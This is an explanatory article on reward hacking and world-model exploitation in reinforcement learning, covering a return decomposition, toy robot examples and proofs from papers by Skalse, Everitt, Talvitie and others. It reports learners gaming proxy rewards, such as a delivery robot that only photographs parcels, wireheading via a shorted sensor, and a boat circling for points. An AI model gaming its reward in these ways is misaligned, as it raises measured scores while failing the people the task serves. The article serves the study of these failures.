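# How approximation errors, faulty world models and broad policy classes let reinforcement learning exploit its reward

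## What the learner maximises and what its designers want

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns how to act by trial and error. The program takes an action, its surroundings change, and a number called the reward scores the outcome. Over many attempts, training shifts the program towards behaviour that collects more reward. Engineers have trained game players, robots and language models this way.

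The reward stands for something the designers want, such as a clean floor, a parcel at the right door or a helpful answer. Designers usually cannot write that goal as a formula, and trying every behaviour in the real world would be impractical, so the learner works from estimates. It may score behaviour with a learned reward, practise in a learned simulation, or use a learned forecast of how well things will turn out. All of these estimates are wrong somewhere. The learner passes over good behaviour that an estimate rates too low, and training pulls it towards behaviour that an estimate rates too high, provided the learner can produce that behaviour.

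*Reward hacking* occurs when training raises the measured reward but lowers the true reward. The measured reward, also called the proxy, is the score that training uses, while the true reward is the score that would capture what the designers want. *Model exploitation* occurs when the return predicted by a learned simulation rises but the return in the real environment falls. Both failures come from a gap between an estimated return and the true one.

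### States, policies and returns

A robot vacuum cleaner works in a flat with two rooms, a dirty kitchen and a fairly clean hall. Its *state* is the room it is in, and its *actions* are to stay or to cross to the other room. The *dynamics*, written T, give the probability of each next state for each state and action. Here, crossing usually works, but the robot occasionally catches on the door sill. A *policy*, written π, gives the probability of each action in each state. "Stay in the kitchen" is a policy, and so is "cross every minute".

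Suppose each minute in the kitchen earns 1 point and each minute in the hall earns 0.2. The learner gives later points less weight by multiplying a reward t minutes away by γ^t, where the discount factor γ is at least 0 and less than 1. The *return* is the sum of these discounted rewards. With γ = 0.9, a machine that stays in the kitchen for ever gets a return of 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. For any γ, this sum is 1/(1 − γ), which is called the *effective horizon* and is roughly the number of future steps that count. Increasing γ to 0.99 raises it to 100.

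*Visit counts* record how often, with later steps discounted, a policy takes each action in each state. If the machine starts in the kitchen and never catches on the sill, staying put gives the kitchen a count of 10 and the hall a count of 0. Crossing every minute gives the kitchen 5.26 and the hall 4.74. To get the return, multiply each count by the points and add up: 10 for the first policy, and 5.26 × 1 + 4.74 × 0.2 = 6.21 for the second. Mathematicians call this operation an inner product and write it with angle brackets:

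J(π) = ⟨R, F⟩

Here J(π) is the true return of the policy, R lists the true reward for every state and action, and F lists the policy's visit counts under the real dynamics T. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) builds its analysis on this formula. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) applies it to cases where the dynamics may also be wrong.

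The formula separates what an outcome is worth from how often it happens, and the return responds differently to errors in the two. If the visits are fixed, halving an error in the reward halves its effect on the return. An error in the dynamics has a non-linear effect, because one wrong probability changes every later visit. If the machine sticks on the sill more often than expected, for example, it is more often in a different room from then on, where different transitions apply. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* gives this non-linearity as one reason why results about faulty rewards do not automatically carry over to faulty models of the world. In some degenerate cases, the dynamics do not affect the return. One is γ = 0, since then nothing after the first action counts. Another, for any γ, is a task in which neither the reward nor any of the policies depends on the state, since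 then it makes no difference where an action leads.

The *policy class* is the set of policies the learner could end up with. A vacuum cleaner whose software offers two cleaning programs has a class of two. A large neural network that maps camera images to motor commands has an enormous class, because some setting of its weights could produce almost any behaviour. A class is *broad* if it rules out few behaviours.

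### The estimates and where they go wrong

A learner may replace R with a measured reward R̂ (read "R-hat"), such as a network fitted to human ratings. It may replace T with a *world model* T̂, which is a learned prediction of the next state given a state and an action. By feeding the model's predictions back into the model, the learner can generate sequences of events that never took place, called imagined trajectories. It may also replace the long sum of future rewards with a *value function*, or critic, which directly estimates the total future reward from a state or action.

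Some systems use all of these at once. According to the survey *Physical AI* (2026), DreamerV3 fits a world model to real experience, generates imagined trajectories, and updates its policy and critic from the predicted states and rewards. MuZero, an earlier system for board games and Atari, learns just enough of the dynamics to predict reward, value and the quantities its policy needs, according to another survey, *World Models* (2026). It does not reconstruct what the screen or board looks like. *On Training in Imagination* (Timor, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues, 2026) reserves the phrase "training in imagination" for the case where learned dynamics generate the trajectories, a learned reward scores them, and the learner has no contact with the real environment while it updates the policy.

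Such estimates can be systematically wrong when a problem has too many states to estimate each one separately. With a few dozen states, a program can keep a table with one entry per state and correct each entry on its own. Camera images or sentences have far more possible states than any table could hold, so designers fit a function with a limited number of adjustable weights to a limited set of examples, which is known as function approximation. Changing a weight to correct the estimate in one state changes the estimates in many others. This lets experience in one state improve guesses about similar states, but it also means that the function cannot match every state exactly. Fitting minimises average error over the data, so states that rarely occur in the data have little effect on the weights. The function still gives estimates for those states, but they depend mostly on the weights needed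 to fit other states.

A learner that picks the behaviour with the highest estimated value tends to overestimate that value, even when each individual estimate is as likely to be too high as too low. Suppose it compares untried behaviours that are all truly worth 0, and its estimates have independent errors spread evenly between −1 and 1. The expected error of the highest estimate is 0 with one behaviour, 0.5 with three, 0.8 with nine and 0.98 with a hundred. The individual estimates are no less accurate with a hundred behaviours than with one, but the learner has more of them to pick the highest from. Real errors are rarely independent, so these figures illustrate the direction of the effect but don't predict its size.

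A second difficulty is that the learner changes its own data. A world model fitted to an early policy's trips covers the states that policy visited, but the policy visits different states as it changes. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026), a survey of video models, notes that when a policy is trained in imagination, the generated data follow the current policy, errors compound along the trajectories it chooses, and a fixed simulator fails most often on the states that a changed policy visits. *Sample-Efficient Learning from Agent Experience* (2026) gives an example from a text-based task in which a language model stood in for the environment. The policy tried to dance in a closet. The model's output stated that dancing was impossible there and, in the next line, that the score had gone up by ten points. The policy's next move was to sing. This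 single transcript doesn't show how often such errors happen, but it does show a false reward for an imagined event changing what the policy did next.

Training commonly moves a critic's estimate for a state towards the reward just received plus the critic's own discounted estimate for the next state. An overestimate for one state therefore spreads to the estimates for the states that lead to it.

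### The gap in three terms

Write F̂ for the visit counts that the world model T̂ predicts for a policy. The estimated return is then ⟨R̂, F̂⟩, and the true return is ⟨R, F⟩. To compare them, write each estimate as the truth plus an error: R̂ is R plus (R̂ − R), and F̂ is F plus (F̂ − F). Multiplying out, exactly as with (a + b)(c + d), gives four products. One of them is the true return. Subtract it and three remain:

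⟨R̂, F̂⟩ − ⟨R, F⟩ = ⟨R̂ − R, F⟩ + ⟨R, F̂ − F⟩ + ⟨R̂ − R, F̂ − F⟩

The first term on the right is *reward error on real visits*, which arises when the measured reward gives the wrong value to states the policy actually visits. The second is *dynamics error scored by the true reward*. It arises when the model predicts the wrong events and their true reward differs from that of the real ones. The third is an *interaction*, the reward error on the difference between imagined and real visits. It vanishes if the reward is right everywhere, because R̂ − R is then zero, or if the model predicts the visits correctly, because F̂ − F is then zero.

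The identity is exact, even if the errors are large or systematic and the learner has not found the best policy. But it requires R to have a value in every state that the world model can produce, including states that do not exist.

### A delivery robot

For example, a robot carries parcels to people's doors. Each run ends in one outcome, and only the outcome earns a reward, so we can ignore discounting, and the visit counts are the probabilities of the outcomes. The true reward is 1 for "delivered" and 0 for any other outcome.

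The designers do not have this reward in usable form. Suppose they fit one to ratings from people who judged deliveries by doorstep photographs. This learned reward gives 0.9 to "delivered" and 0 to "stuck". It gives 0.95 to "photographed at the door", where the robot holds the parcel up for the camera and then drives off with it, because those pictures are especially clear. The world model was trained on few collisions, and at certain spots it wrongly predicts that a robot driving at a wall will go into it. The learned reward gives 1.3 to "inside the wall", a state that only the world model produces and that no rater ever saw.

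Policy A drives to the door with ordinary care. It delivers 80% of the time and otherwise gets stuck, as the world model correctly predicts. Policy B goes to the door but only takes the photograph. Policies C and D drive at different points on the wall. The model predicts that C will emerge on the far side and deliver, and that D will come to rest inside the wall, but in reality both get stuck.

| Policy | Real outcome | Predicted outcome | True return | Estimated return | Reward error on real visits | Dynamics error | Interaction |
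|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | delivered 80%, stuck 20% | the same | 0.8 | 0.72 | −0.08 | 0 | 0 |
| B | photographed | photographed | 0 | 0.95 | +0.95 | 0 | 0 |
| C | stuck | delivered | 0 | 0.9 | 0 | +1 | −0.1 |
| D | stuck | inside the wall | 0 | 1.3 | 0 | 0 | +1.3 |

In each row the last three figures add up to the estimated return minus the true return. In B, the learned reward gives the wrong value to an outcome that really happens. In C, the model wrongly predicts a delivery, which would be worth 1, and the learned reward lowers the estimate slightly because it undervalues deliveries by 0.1. The error in D comes entirely from the interaction between the reward and dynamics errors. D really leads to "stuck", which the learned reward values correctly. The model instead predicts being inside a wall, but the true reward for that is also 0, so the false prediction alone would cause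 no error in the estimate. Correcting either the reward or the dynamics lowers the estimate for D from 1.3 to 0, since with correct dynamics the model predicts "stuck".

Correcting only the reward or only the dynamics is not enough. If only the reward is corrected, the estimates for A, B, C and D become 0.8, 0, 1 and 0, and the learner picks C. If only the dynamics are corrected, the estimates become 0.72, 0.95, 0 and 0, and the learner picks B. In both cases the learner no longer picks D, but the customer still gets no parcel. The learner returns to A only when both the reward and the dynamics are corrected.

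If all the errors stay fixed and only the policy class grows, the learner's choice changes. With the class {A}, it picks A, which has an estimated return of 0.72 and a true return of 0.8. With {A, B}, it picks B, which has an estimated return of 0.95 and a true return of 0. With all four policies available, it picks D, which has an estimated return of 1.3 and a true return of 0. Anyone tracking the estimated return as the class grew would see steady improvement. The learned reward and the world model were just as faulty when the class held only A, but the robot still delivered parcels because no policy in that class led to the places where the faults were.

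Widening the policy class can help or harm, depending on which policies it adds. If {A} gained a more careful policy that delivers 95% of the time, that policy's estimated return would be 0.855, so the learner would choose it and the customers would benefit. Errors in the estimates mislead the learner only if they differ from policy to policy by more than the estimates would otherwise differ. If every estimate were 0.3 too high, the ranking would not change, and the learner would choose the same policy.

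### States that only the model produces

Correcting the reward is difficult in the case of D because somebody would have to label a picture of the state "inside the wall", and no camera will ever take one. Talvitie (2018), in *Learning the Reward Function for a Misspecified Model*, points out that ordinary data cannot settle what such a state is worth. A reward function could assign it any value and still be perfectly accurate in every state the environment can reach. The example above set the value to 0 because the parcel is undelivered. If the designers had assigned x instead, the dynamics term for D would have been x and the interaction 1.3 − x. The total gap would still be 1.3, so how much of it counts as interaction is partly a matter of convention.

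Talvitie studies the opposite case, in which an imagined state gets too low a reward. In a simplified video game called Shooter, a ship fires bullets at targets. A hit in the bullseye earns 20 points, any other hit earns 10, and each shot deducts 1. The world model predicts every pixel of the next image from a patch of pixels around it. The patch is too small, so when a bullet strikes, the model predicts a malformed explosion that never appears in the real game. A person who knows the game would write a reward function that rewards only proper explosions. It gives nothing for the malformed one, so a perfect shot looks worthless in the model. In the three-part split, ignoring the point deducted for the shot, the dynamics error is −20. If the reward function gave 20 to the malformed image, the interaction would be +20 and the two would cancel. Interaction can therefore also correct an estimate.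 For this reason, Talvitie recommends training the reward function on the flawed states the model produces, and supports this with experiments.

The algebra in that paper is close to the split used here. Talvitie adds and subtracts a single mixed product to get two pieces, the reward error on real visits and the dynamics error scored by the *learned* reward. The second piece equals the sum of the dynamics term and the interaction. This split is simpler, but it does not distinguish C from D, even though no correction of the reward would fix C. *Understanding Rollout Error in Graph World Models* (2026) similarly attributes errors in predicted reward to the reward model's own inaccuracy and to its scoring of wrong imagined states in place of the true ones.

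Timor and colleagues also use one term for the reward and one for the dynamics, but their terms give an upper limit on the size of the gap. The reward term depends on the learned reward's largest error over all states and actions. These include imagined states as well as real ones, so the limit covers the interaction without a separate term for it. In the delivery example, the largest reward error is the 1.3 inside the wall, even for policy A, which never goes near a wall in reality or in the model. This worst-case limit is useful for guarantees, but the exact split is better for finding out which estimate misled a particular policy.

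Where a critic replaces the full return, there is a fourth term. Write V̂(π) for the critic's estimate of a policy's return. The difference between V̂(π) and the true return is the three terms above plus

V̂(π) − ⟨R̂, F̂⟩

which is the critic's error in summing up the rewards that the learned reward and the world model imply. Suppose the critic put policy B at 1.4 when the learned reward implies 0.95. The fourth term would be +0.45, and if the critic were right about the other policies, B would overtake D. The extra term also covers learners without a world model. If all the data come from the real environment, F̂ equals F, the dynamics error and the interaction disappear, and the gap consists of reward error and critic error. In a game with an exact score the reward error goes too, and any overestimate is the critic's. Many systems lie in between: they imagine a few steps and let the critic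 fill in the rest, which shortens the stretch over which the world model can go wrong and gives the critic's errors more weight.

### Where the phrase "reward channel" comes from

In the literature on this problem, the phrase "reward channel" goes back to *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017). The channel is the route by which an evaluation reaches the learner. It can fail because a scoring program has a bug, somebody deceives the supervisor, a sensor breaks, or the learner takes control of the signal itself, which the field calls wireheading. One of the paper's examples is a hypothetical house robot that discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor and yields the maximum reading. Another is a real program, trained on a boat-racing game, that lost every race but found it could score highly by circling in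 a small lagoon and hitting the same targets repeatedly.

Everitt and colleagues' formal model adds a corruption function to the usual description of states, actions and dynamics. In each state, this function turns the true reward into the reward the learner observes. In the shower it turns every reward into the maximum, and in most other states it changes nothing. Engineers had long allowed for noisy reward channels, in which errors average out. Everitt and colleagues stress that it is harder to deal with an observed reward that is wrong in the same direction every time the learner visits a state. They considered assuming that observed and true reward never differ by more than some small amount, but rejected the assumption because all their examples violate it. The assumption would have helped in the delivery robot example. With correct dynamics and a learned reward within 0.1 of the truth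 everywhere, A would have scored at least 0.7 and B at most 0.1.

Without some outside assumption about where the reward signal can be corrupted, the learner cannot detect the fault, because any set of observed rewards could be either accurate or the reverse of the true rewards. A robot that gets high readings in the shower and low readings for baking cakes cannot tell from the readings alone which of the two is corrupt.

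Skalse and colleagues regard the corrupted and uncorrupted rewards of that model as exactly analogous to the proxy and the true reward, and they doubt that a sharp line separates tampering with the signal from gaming it. However, both accounts assume the real dynamics, so they cover policy B but not C or D. To include those, the notion of a channel has to widen from a signal to behaviour. An *exploitable channel* is then a set of reachable behaviours whose estimated return exceeds their true return by enough to attract the learner. When the rival option has an estimated return of 0.72, the photograph and both routes into the wall qualify.

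## Proofs that exploitable errors exist on broad policy classes

The delivery robot went wrong because its policy class happened to contain one policy that only takes photographs and two that drive at walls. Designers could avoid such failures by leaving out only those details of the reward or the dynamics that never change which policy is better, but on broad policy classes this is almost never possible. Skalse and colleagues worked out when it is possible for rewards, and *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* addresses the same question for world models. Both results use a very strict standard of safety, so judging how much they imply about real training takes some care.

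### Hackable pairs

Two reward functions are *hackable*, relative to a policy class and an environment, if the class contains policies π and π′ such that

J₁(π) > J₁(π′) and J₂(π) < J₂(π′)

where J₁ and J₂ are the returns under the two rewards, with the same dynamics in both. If no such policies exist, the rewards are *unhackable*. In the delivery example, A and B make the true reward and the learned reward hackable, since A has the higher true return and B has the higher return under the learned reward. Ties don't count. A proxy may give two policies the same return when their true returns differ.

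Two kinds of unhackable pair are of little interest. A reward is *trivial* on a class if every policy in the class gets the same return, so it never ranks two policies in the opposite order from any other reward. Two rewards are *equivalent* if they rank all the policies identically, as when one is double the other. Skalse and colleagues asked whether any other unhackable pairs exist.

Their definition covers every pair of policies in the class, including pairs far from the optimum, because nobody can predict which policies training will pass through. Learners often settle on suboptimal behaviour, and a better-tuned learner may suddenly find something different. Skalse and colleagues cite a simulated runner called Half-Cheetah that started cartwheeling and beat earlier scores by so much that it broke the simulator.

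The main example is a robot that can clean any combination of an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The true reward is 1 for each clean room, written [1, 1, 1]. One proxy, [1, 1, 0], omits the kitchen, and another, [1, 0, 0], counts only the attic.

| Rooms cleaned | True return [1, 1, 1] | Proxy [1, 1, 0] | Proxy [1, 0, 0] |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| attic | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| bedroom | 1 | 1 | 0 |
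| kitchen | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| attic, bedroom | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| attic, kitchen | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| bedroom, kitchen | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| all three | 3 | 2 | 1 |

With the proxy [1, 1, 0], a policy with a higher proxy return never has a lower true return. The worst true return among policies with a proxy return of 1 is 1, which equals the best true return among policies with a proxy return of 0, and the same pattern holds between proxy returns of 2 and 1. The proxy [1, 0, 0] is hackable because cleaning only the attic has a higher proxy return than cleaning the bedroom and kitchen (1 versus 0) but a lower true return (1 versus 2).

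Rounding values can make a proxy hackable, just as omitting them can. If the rooms' true values are [1, 1.5, 2], the proxy [1, 1, 1] is unhackable. If the kitchen is worth 3 instead of 2, the proxy is hackable, because it ranks the attic and bedroom together above the kitchen alone, even though together they are worth only 2.5. Skalse and colleagues' rule of thumb is that designers can omit details as long as the omitted details together matter less than any single detail they keep.

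### Mixing the best and worst policies

The proxy [1, 1, 0] is safe only because the robot has eight fixed policies to choose from. If the robot can also randomize between them, the proxy and the true reward become hackable, even though neither has changed. A policy that cleans the whole house with probability 1/6 each day and otherwise does nothing averages 0.33 under the proxy and 0.5 under the true reward. A policy that cleans only the kitchen every day gets 0 under the proxy and 1 under the true reward. The proxy therefore ranks the first policy higher, while the true reward ranks the second higher.

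The "one day in six" comes from a general argument about *non-stationary* policies, which can depend on everything that has happened so far. (A *stationary* policy depends only on the current state.) Suppose two non-trivial rewards, with returns J₁ and J₂, are unhackable on the class of all non-stationary policies. Then some policy maximises both returns. Let a be a policy that maximises J₁ and b one that maximises J₂. If a has the same J₂ as b, then a maximises both. If a has a lower J₂ than b, it can't have a higher J₁, because that would make the rewards hackable, so b maximises both. By the same reasoning, some policy minimises both returns.

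Suppose the learner tosses a weighted coin once, at the start, and follows the best policy throughout with probability λ and the worst policy otherwise. As λ goes from 0 to 1, both returns rise linearly from their minimum to their maximum. So for any policy π, exactly one mixture matches its J₁, at λ = α, and exactly one matches its J₂, at λ = β. If α and β differ, the mixture halfway between them has a higher return than π under one reward and a lower return under the other, so the rewards are hackable, contrary to assumption. Hence α = β for every policy, and both rewards rank all policies by this one number, which makes them equivalent.

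For the robot that cleans only the kitchen, α is 1/3 under the true reward and β is 0 under the proxy, so the halfway mixture has λ = 1/6.

This argument doesn't work for stationary policies. Skalse and colleagues give the example of a robot in a hallway. If the robot mixes "always go left" and "always go right" by tossing a coin once, it goes all the way in one direction. A stationary policy can't depend on the earlier toss, so the robot has to toss again at every step and wanders back and forth.

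### Classes that contain an open set

For stationary policies, Skalse and colleagues use geometry. A stationary policy in the two-room flat is defined by two numbers, the probability p of crossing when the vacuum cleaner is in the kitchen and the probability q of crossing when it is in the hall, so each policy is a point in a square. A class of policies contains an *open set* if it includes all the points in some disc, however small. With more states and actions, the space has one dimension for each pairing of a state with an action other than the first, and the disc becomes a ball. The class must therefore include some policy and every policy that can be made from it by sufficiently small changes to the action probabilities in any combination of states.

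Their theorem is that if a class contains an open set, any two rewards that are non-trivial and unhackable on it are equivalent on it. (The abstract of the paper omits the equivalent case and mentions only constant rewards.)

The proof represents each policy by its visit counts. The return is the inner product of the reward and the visit counts, so policies with equal returns under a given reward lie on a hyperplane. Each of the two rewards has one such hyperplane through any given policy inside the ball. If the two hyperplanes cross, they divide the nearby points into wedges, and in one wedge J₁ is higher and J₂ is lower than at that policy. The class contains every nearby policy, including one in that wedge, so the rewards are hackable. The hyperplanes of an unhackable pair must therefore coincide. Because returns are linear in the visit counts, this result extends from the ball to the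 whole class.

In a later post, *Defining and Characterising Reward Hacking*, Skalse points out that functions in general need not behave like this. For example, tanh(x) rises everywhere, while ReLU(x) is 0 for negative x and equals x otherwise. The two never order a pair of numbers in opposite ways, yet they are not equivalent. Two rewards cannot be related in this way because returns are linear in the visit counts.

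### Finite classes and a correction

Skalse and colleagues also gave a proof of the more hopeful claim that, for any finite policy class and any reward R₁, there is a non-trivial reward that is unhackable with respect to R₁ and not equivalent to it. The proof gradually changes R₁ into −R₁, which reverses every preference between policies. Before the first preference reverses, it must become a tie. Stopping at that tie gives a reward that ranks two policies equally where R₁ preferred one, but reverses none of R₁'s preferences.

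The original theorem required only two policies with different visit counts. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* shows that the visit counts must also not all lie on one line. If they do, every reward ranks the policies in one order, in the reverse order, or all equal. The proof needs a reward that ties some policies with different visit counts but not all of them, and no such reward exists in this case. Two points always lie on a line, so the original theorem fails when there are only two policies. The paper calls this a minor oversight that leaves the main conclusions intact.

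The finite theorem covers all *deterministic* policies, which always take the same action in the same state, because a finite environment has only finitely many of them. Skalse and colleagues computed every ranking for an environment with two states, two actions and four deterministic policies. They found that rewards can produce only 12 of the 24 strict rankings, and that any reward that ties three of the policies also ties the fourth. Skalse concedes in a post that the theorem essentially works by making a small change to the true reward, so it is unlikely to be useful in practice. A designer would have to know the true reward almost completely to construct the safe proxy.

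*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) includes a proof that its repaired reward and the true reward are unhackable on a class of only two policies, the reference policy and the policy that is optimal for the repaired reward. This is a useful guarantee about the policy training would end with if it reached the optimum, but it doesn't cover the policies that training passes through on the way.

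Some policy classes are infinite but contain no open set, such as a few lines through policy space. Skalse and colleagues give one example that allows a non-trivial, non-equivalent unhackable pair of reward functions and another in which the same simplified reward contradicts the original. They have no general rule for such classes.

### Exploitable world models

For world models, the reward stays fixed and the dynamics change. Transition models T and T′ are *exploitable*, relative to a policy class and a task, if the class contains policies π and π′ such that

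J_T(π) > J_T(π′) and J_T′(π) < J_T′(π′)

Policies A and C from the delivery example meet this definition under the true reward. In reality A returns 0.8 and C returns 0, but the world model predicts 0.8 for A and 1 for C.

The mixing argument applies unchanged to transition models, because choosing between two policies by a coin toss at the start averages their returns under any dynamics. Any two transition models that are non-trivial and not equivalent are therefore exploitable on the class of all non-stationary policies.

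The proof with flat sheets does not carry over to transition models. It needs each policy to have a single set of visit counts, so that both rewards can be drawn in the same space. Under two transition models, each policy has two sets of counts, and the return is not linear in the transition probabilities. The proof for finite classes also fails, because it relies on the path from R₁ to −R₁, and a transition model has no negative, since probabilities can't fall below zero.

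*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* gets around this by treating the return as a function of the policy itself. For finite states and actions, this function is always a ratio of two polynomials in the action probabilities, because the return solves a set of linear equations whose coefficients depend on those probabilities. For the vacuum cleaner with γ = 0.9, starting in the kitchen and never catching on the sill, it works out as

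J(p, q) = 2 + 8(1 + 9q)/(1 + 9p + 9q)

Setting p = q = 1 gives 6.21, the return found earlier for crossing every minute.

Suppose a world model predicts that the robot catches on the sill half the time when it tries to cross. We get the return under this model from the same formula, with p and q halved. We can compare a *one-way* policy, which leaves the kitchen with probability 0.1 each minute and never comes back (p = 0.1, q = 0), with a *shuttling* policy, which crosses often in both directions (p = 0.6, q = 0.8).

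| Policy | Real return | Return in the world model |
|---|---|---|
| one-way | 6.21 | 7.52 |
| shuttling | 6.82 | 7.04 |

The imagined sill keeps the one-way robot in the kitchen longer, which raises its estimate more than it raises the other. In reality, the robot soon leaves and spends the rest of its time in a fairly clean hall.

### The proof from gradients

The general proof compares gradients. At any point in the square, the *gradient* of a return is an arrow pointing in the direction where the return rises fastest. With two transition models, each policy has two arrows, one for each model, and their directions can be related in three ways.

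If the arrows are independent, meaning that they don't lie along the same line, some direction raises one return and lowers the other. A small step forwards in that direction and a small step backwards give two policies that the models rank in opposite orders. If the arrows are directly opposed, a step along either one also raises one return and lowers the other. Most of the proof deals with the remaining case, where the arrows are aligned wherever both are non-zero throughout an open set. A relation between ratios of polynomials that holds on a small patch holds everywhere, and the paper uses this to extend the alignment from the patch to all policies that give every action a positive probability. It then shows that policies with equal returns under one model also have equal returns under the other. Each return is therefore an increasing function of the other, so the models rank all policies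 alike.

Therefore, on any policy class that contains an open set, two non-trivial returns that are not equivalent must rank some pair of policies in opposite orders. The paper calls this a *value inversion*. If the returns differ only in their dynamics, the inversion is model exploitation. If they differ only in their rewards, it is reward hacking, and the theorem of Skalse and colleagues follows as a special case. The theorem allows any two returns, so it should also apply when both the reward and the dynamics are wrong. But it assumes that every state is reachable, and the inside of the wall is not reachable in reality, so the proof as written does not cover policy D.

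An inversion exists however small the error is. If the vacuum cleaner's world model were wrong about the sill only one time in a million, the arrows would still point in very slightly different directions, so there would be an inversion somewhere in the square, though it would be far too small to matter.

Ruling out bad or erratic policies does not remove the inversions. The class of *near-optimal* policies contains every policy whose return is within some fixed ε > 0 of the best. The class of *near-deterministic* policies contains every policy that, in each state, gives one action a probability of at least some fixed δ < 1. Both classes contain open sets, so both theorems apply. If near-optimality is measured by the proxy, the proxy returns within the class differ by at most ε, but the true returns may differ by much more. Skalse's post adds the class of all policies sufficiently close to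 a given base policy. The theorem therefore still applies when designers keep the learner near a reference policy, although doing so may well limit the damage.

### From exploitation to hacking, but not back

The 2026 paper also shows that every case of exploitation yields a case of hacking. Given two policies that the models rank in opposite orders, it constructs a new reward by subtracting the real visit counts of the truly better policy from those of the truly worse one. A's counts are 80% "delivered" and 20% "stuck", and C's are 100% "stuck", so the new reward is −0.8 for "delivered" and +0.8 for "stuck". Under real dynamics, A's return is then −0.48 and C's is 0.8, the reverse of the true ranking. The construction always works because the gap between the two new returns is the squared distance between the visit counts. This shows that the two failures have the same form, but not that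 a team with a faulty world model is likely to have a faulty reward too, since nobody would choose to reward getting stuck.

The converse fails. Suppose one reward gives 1 for action a₁ and another gives 1 for action a₂, and the class contains only "always a₁" and "always a₂". The rewards are hackable, but neither return depends on where the actions lead, so no transition model, however wrong, can be exploitable on that class.

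Another counterexample shows that the world-model version of the finite theorem, which would guarantee a non-equivalent, unexploitable pair of models, is false. An environment has two equally likely starting states, s₀ and s₁, and the learner earns 1 each time it takes a₀ in s₀ or a₁ in s₁. Of the three policies in the class, one always takes the rewarded action, one never does, and one takes a₀ everywhere. With γ = 0.9, the first returns 10, the second returns 0, and the third returns between 0.5 and 9.5, depending on the dynamics. Every transition model therefore gives the same ranking of the policies, so no two models are non-equivalent.

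The paper introduces this result by saying that exploitation persists even in finite policy sets, but the counterexample doesn't support that. In it, no two models are exploitable, so a designer could plan with any world model, however inaccurate, without getting a ranking wrong. Whether there is a simple condition for finite classes remains open, though the paper says there probably isn't one.

### Does a neural network's policy class contain an open set?

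Both theorems require a policy class in which the action probabilities in each state can vary independently, at least slightly. A table with separate entries for every state meets this condition, but a neural network may not, because it uses the same weights for every state.

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* contains an example, used there only to illustrate definitions, in which sharing one action probability across states removes exploitability. The environment has three states and two actions, so its stationary policies fill a three-dimensional space. The paper plots only policies that take action a₀ with the same probability θ in every state, which form a curve through that space. One transition model keeps 70% of the other's probabilities and spreads the remaining 30% evenly over the three states. Both returns rise with θ along the curve, so the two models rank the policies on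 it identically, but their rankings differ over the full space. Near the policy that always takes a₀, raising the probability of a₀ in the first state adds about six times as much return as raising it in the third state under the original model, but only about four times as much under the modified one. The gradients of the two returns are therefore linearly independent there, so the models are exploitable on the full class.

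The same thing happens with the vacuum cleaner. If p and q must be equal, raising them lowers the return both in reality and in the world model with the sticky sill. This constraint rules out the one-way and shuttling policies, because their values of p and q differ.

A policy class that depends smoothly on a network's weights cannot contain an open set of policies if the policy space has more dimensions than the network has weights. Suppose a language model has a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and its state is the text so far. Texts of three tokens alone give 1.25 × 10¹⁴ states, each with 49,999 free probabilities. A network with a trillion weights has far fewer weights than this space has dimensions, so its policy class contains no open set and the theorems do not apply to it directly. The policy class of a large network on a small control task may well contain one, provided that the weights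 can change the probabilities in each state independently.

A policy class that contains no open set can still allow exploitation. A computer search over random transition models found two that are exploitable with respect to the original model along the same one-parameter curve. The step that produces an inversion from independent or opposed gradients also works for gradients with respect to the weights. If some small change to a network's weights raises the estimated return and lowers the true one, the network's class contains an inversion, whatever its dimension. Sharing weights removes only the guarantee that such a change exists whenever the rankings differ somewhere. With billions of weights, the two gradients are very unlikely to be aligned at every setting.

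### Objections to the definitions

Both papers assume finitely many states and actions, and rewards that depend only on the current state and action. Neither covers continuous motion or a robot that sees only part of its surroundings. The 2026 paper leaves these cases to future work. It notes that a solution for continuous states might also cover partial observation, since a partly observed problem can be rewritten as one about the learner's beliefs, which vary continuously.

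A more serious objection is that the definitions are binary and ignore the size of an inversion. A pair of reward functions counts as hackable whether the inversion lowers the true return by a millionth of a point or causes severe harm. Skalse and colleagues accept that their definition is "arguably too strict", and suggest counting an inversion only if the true returns differ by more than some ε. The 2026 paper calls its own notion restrictive and adopts a similar threshold, requiring the gaps in both true and proxy return to exceed ε. It uses this threshold to derive a planning horizon short enough to rule out larger inversions.

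Even a threshold doesn't show whether the outcome is harmful. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, object that theoretical work often measures performance against the best possible, and so cannot separate suboptimal results from catastrophic ones. They propose comparing performance with the *baseline value*, which is the value of what happens if nobody deploys the system, and the *orthogonal value*, which is that of a simple course of events unrelated to human preferences. A system does harm if it falls below the baseline, and the harm becomes catastrophic as its performance drops towards the orthogonal value. By this standard, the cleaning robot with the proxy [1, 0, 0] does no harm. The proxy is hackable, but every policy that maximises it cleans the attic, which leaves the house cleaner than it would be without a robot.

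The definitions are also symmetric, so they count good behaviour that the proxy underrates as well as bad behaviour that it overrates. Skalse and colleagues regard this symmetry as the main problem with how strict the definitions are. A dishwashing robot is very unlikely to solve climate change by accident, so it hardly matters that its proxy would give no credit for it. However, they worry about *simple* behaviour with a low proxy return and a high true return. A learner may pick up such behaviour early in training, which leads the designers to trust the proxy. The learner may then abandon the behaviour as its proxy return rises further.

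Finally, the theorems do not predict whether training will find an exploitable error. Skalse and colleagues stress that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking" and call for experiments. They cite Pan and colleagues' tests of hand-made proxies, in which hacking occurred in five of nine settings. Skalse and colleagues advise using a learned reward to produce a policy under controlled conditions, then checking that policy before deploying it.

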